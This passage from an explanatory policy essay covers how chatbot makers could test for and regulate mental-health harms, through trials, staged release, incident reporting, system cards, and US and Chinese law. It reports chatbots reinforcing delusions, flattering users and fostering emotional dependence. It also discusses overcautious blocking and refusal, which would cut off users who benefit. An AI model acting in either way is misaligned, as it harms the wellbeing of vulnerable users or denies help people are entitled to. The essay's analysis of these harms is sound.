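A trial needs far fewer people if it measures something that changes a little in many users. It would need about 3,100 people to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in hours of sleep, with the same chances of error. Similar measures include how strongly users hold a false belief and how much time they spend with friends.

For two of the three failures, these measurements capture the harm almost directly. Losing contact with friends is part of emotional dependence, and a lower score on a test taken without the chatbot shows that someone has failed to learn. A trial of a few thousand people could therefore find both failures before release.

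For psychosis, the measurements are only warning signs, and improving a warning sign may not improve the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with such heartbeats were more likely to die. A randomized trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths, even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats.

Sleep is probably the best of the candidates. Freeman and colleagues reported in 2017 that treating insomnia in a trial of 3,755 university students also slightly reduced paranoia and hallucinations. Sleep therefore seems to influence these experiences as well as accompany them. Most of the students had only mild symptoms, though, so the trial doesn't show that better sleep prevents psychotic illness. Social withdrawal is harder to interpret because it is often an early symptom of psychosis. Conviction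 is also ambiguous, since a person can be certain of a conspiracy theory without being ill.

A company would have good reason to delay a chatbot that reduced its users' sleep by half an hour a night, whether or not the lost sleep led to psychosis. Finding no average change in sleep or conviction would be less informative, because a few vulnerable people could still have become much worse. Researchers should therefore also examine the participants who changed most. They should also recruit some people who will use the product heavily, since participants in the ChatGPT trial averaged only about five minutes a day, and we can learn little from that about people who talk to a chatbot all night.

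### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to its staff, then to volunteers, then to a small share of users, and expands the release only if nothing serious goes wrong. This follows Collingridge's advice, since withdrawing a version from 1% of users is easier than withdrawing it from everyone.

Large companies could use staged releases to get enough people for a comparison. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so a comparison of 164,000 people would involve about 0.02% of them. If the company randomly chose who received the new version first, the only loss to the others would be getting it later.

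The outcome is hard to measure because a company knows what people type but usually doesn't know who has gone to the hospital. It would need users' permission to see their medical records, and people who are becoming paranoid might be the least likely to agree. Comparing two versions could also show that the new one is worse than the old, but not that either is safe.

A study can also miss a harm by ending too soon. Following two million people for a month provides about as many person-years as following 164,000 for a year, but it can't reveal a harm that takes three months to develop. Companies that replace their models every few months may never observe one version for long enough. They could keep a small, randomly chosen group of consenting users on the same version for a year, apart from urgent safety fixes.

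Before a staged release, a company also needs to set limits at which it will halt the release. OpenAI first gave its April 2025 update to a small number of users, but it looked mainly at whether they liked it. A company could instead commit in writing to halting the release if the share of users active between midnight and five in the morning rises by more than a tenth.

### Monitoring and reporting after release

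Medicine regulators accept that trials will miss rare harms, so they keep collecting reports after approval. In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea in infants. In the trials before approval, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with one of about 4,600 who received a placebo. Chance could explain that difference. Within a year of approval, a national reporting system had received 15 reports of the blockage, and officials suspended the vaccine. Later studies estimated the extra risk at roughly one in 10,000. The makers of the next two vaccines each ran trials with more than 60,000 infants.

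The system worked partly because a bowel blockage is sudden and unmistakable, and because doctors knew which infants had received which vaccine. Psychosis often begins gradually, and a doctor may not know that a patient uses a chatbot, let alone which version. The company has the conversations and the doctor has the diagnosis, but they don't routinely share this information, so in Leveson's terms the feedback is missing at the level of the whole industry.

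Public incident databases only partly fill this gap. Popchanovska and colleagues used 9,705 entries from three of these databases, with a single media article representing each entry. The entries record companies' reported responses, but nobody has verified that the companies carried them out or that they helped. Popchanovska and colleagues add that corporate denial can prolong harm by delaying information that regulators and courts need.

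JCOTS proposes that companies report harmful incidents and user complaints to Virginia's health agencies, and that community mental health services supply data on crises linked to digital products. Reports from clinicians would work more like the reporting system for medicines, because they wouldn't depend on a company noticing the harm. In Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health*, Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo of the research institute Data & Society call for audit trails that record when a chatbot detected a risk, what it tried and where it failed. If the trails also included the product version, independent reviewers could see whether failures rose after an update.

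### What companies tested for in 2026

Developers publish their safety tests in documents called system cards. OpenAI's now cover two of the three failures. In October 2025, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies. The next month, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1 included both subjects in the safety review before release and listed delusions, psychosis and mania under mental health.

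In these tests, another language model checks whether a reply breaks OpenAI's rules. The conversations resemble difficult examples from real use, so the results don't measure how often failures occur among ordinary users. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 added mental health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies. OpenAI also simulated deployment to forecast how often the model would produce forbidden content. When it updated GPT-5.6 that August, it published its first tests dedicated to users under 18.

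Anthropic tests how its models respond to both single messages and longer conversations about users' well-being. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found that some replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse than those of earlier models. It largely corrected this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site. This changed the product rather than the model, so another company building a chatbot on the same model would have to write its own safety instructions.

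Anthropic reports that the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, answered single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. A newer model isn't necessarily safer in every respect, so developers have to repeat the whole set of tests for each release.

These tests cover much more than OpenAI's did in April 2025, but they still measure what the model writes, not what happens to the user. JCOTS also points to a lack of independent, verifiable testing, so outsiders have to trust the companies' own figures.

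### What the law requires

According to JCOTS, 16 American states had passed laws on chatbots by the end of July 2026. Most of these laws focus on crises and disclosure. China's rules go further on dependence and checks before launch.

| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before launch | No safety assessment, but a suicide protocol must be in place | No safety assessment, but a suicide protocol must be in place | Safety assessment, filed with the authorities |
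| Emotional dependence | Break reminders every three hours for known minors | Disclosure that the companion is AI | Ban on inducing dependence; reminders for users who show signs of it |
| Regular reporting | Yearly, from July 2027 | None in the companion law | New assessment after major changes or at set numbers of users |
| Penalties | Lawsuits by injured people, for at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 a day | Fines up to about $30,000; suspension of the service |

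The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which must include referring users to crisis services. Companies will report each year how many referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were in distress or if the software got better at detecting distress. An earlier version of the bill also required regular audits by an independent third party, according to an analysis published by the Legislature, but the final law does not.

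New York's law also requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). It took effect on November 5, 2025, and the state's attorney general can seek the daily penalties (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). Neither state's law requires a company to test whether its chatbot reinforces delusions or makes people dependent.

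Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes rules that took effect on July 15, 2026. Providers must not cater to users excessively, induce dependence or damage users' real relationships. They must assess safety before launch, after major technical changes, and when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The assessment covers how long people use the service and how the provider recognizes users in extreme states. Repeating it as the service grows, a form of staged oversight, makes sense because nobody can know how long people will use a product before it has users. But most of the listed items concern the provider's procedures, so a company could apparently pass without measuring whether its users had become lonelier.

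Which products a law covers matters as much as the duties it imposes. China's rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't provide ongoing emotional interaction. JCOTS cites British research in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. If companies can avoid the rules by describing a general chatbot as an assistant, the rules will miss most of this use. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, including whether it can meet a user's social needs, but JCOTS thinks its exemptions might let mainstream providers avoid the law.

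In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain what steps, if any, they have taken to evaluate the safety of their companion chatbots. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the orders cover, among other subjects, testing and monitoring for negative effects before and after deployment. FTC studies of this kind usually take about five years, but the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that he expected to publish this one in 2027. Regulators face Collingridge's dilemma too, and Ferguson had chosen few companies so that the study wouldn't describe an industry that had already changed.

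### The costs of caution

Any system that watches for dependence or delusions will sometimes be wrong. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) illustrates how quickly errors can multiply, using a test on 30 invented dialogues. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment, such as a fan's to a television character. In the test, a Claude model judged each conversation five times after every message. The table shows how many conversations of each kind the model would have blocked under three rules.

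| Rule for blocking | Parasocial (10) | Only sycophantic (10) | Neither (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five judgments agree | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| At least three agree | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| One is enough | 10 | 9 | 3 |

The strictest rule made no mistakes, but with only 20 harmless conversations tested, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. Claude also wrote the dialogues, which may have made them easier for a Claude model to classify. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of ChatGPT's users each week would interrupt 9 million people.

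The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. A gentle question about sleep does little harm. Ending the conversation, or treating a grieving person as a psychiatric patient, might drive away someone who has nobody else to talk to. Developers can therefore accept more false alarms when the response is mild than when it is drastic.

Better detection also means more intrusive monitoring. In the example of Paul, the missing feedback was a record of his changing state, but that record would be a psychiatric profile held by a company. China requires providers to contact a guardian or emergency contact when they detect a threat to a user's life. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would let adult users choose a trusted contact, which leaves more of the decision to the user. Singh and Garofalo argue that companies should collect little of this data, delete it by default, and train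 on high-risk conversations only with explicit consent. Audit trails partly conflict with that aim, so companies would have to record how the system behaved while deleting as much as possible of what the user said.

Restrictions also harm people who would have benefited from chatbots. Experiments have found that companion chatbots temporarily relieve loneliness, and JCOTS reports that 14% of American adults use chatbots for company or emotional support. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy institute, Ambrose (2026) warns that bans and age checks could cut children off from useful tools, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Just Security, by contrast, published an argument for treating emotional dependence as a risk at every age.

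Restrictions on chatbots can also push people toward worse alternatives. In a test that JCOTS describes, researchers posed as teenagers in a crisis. General chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and companion chatbots only 22% of the time. If general chatbots refused to discuss feelings with teenagers, some teenagers would probably turn to companion chatbots instead.

Delaying a new model has a similar drawback when the old one stays in use. GPT-5 challenged delusions more often than GPT-4o did, so delaying GPT-5 for a year-long trial in 2025 would have left millions of people with the more dangerous model. A developer could instead release the safer model in stages to randomly chosen groups and study its users during the rollout. The case for a long delay is stronger when a company adds something new, such as memory or a romantic persona, because users who wait keep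 a product whose risks the company understands better.
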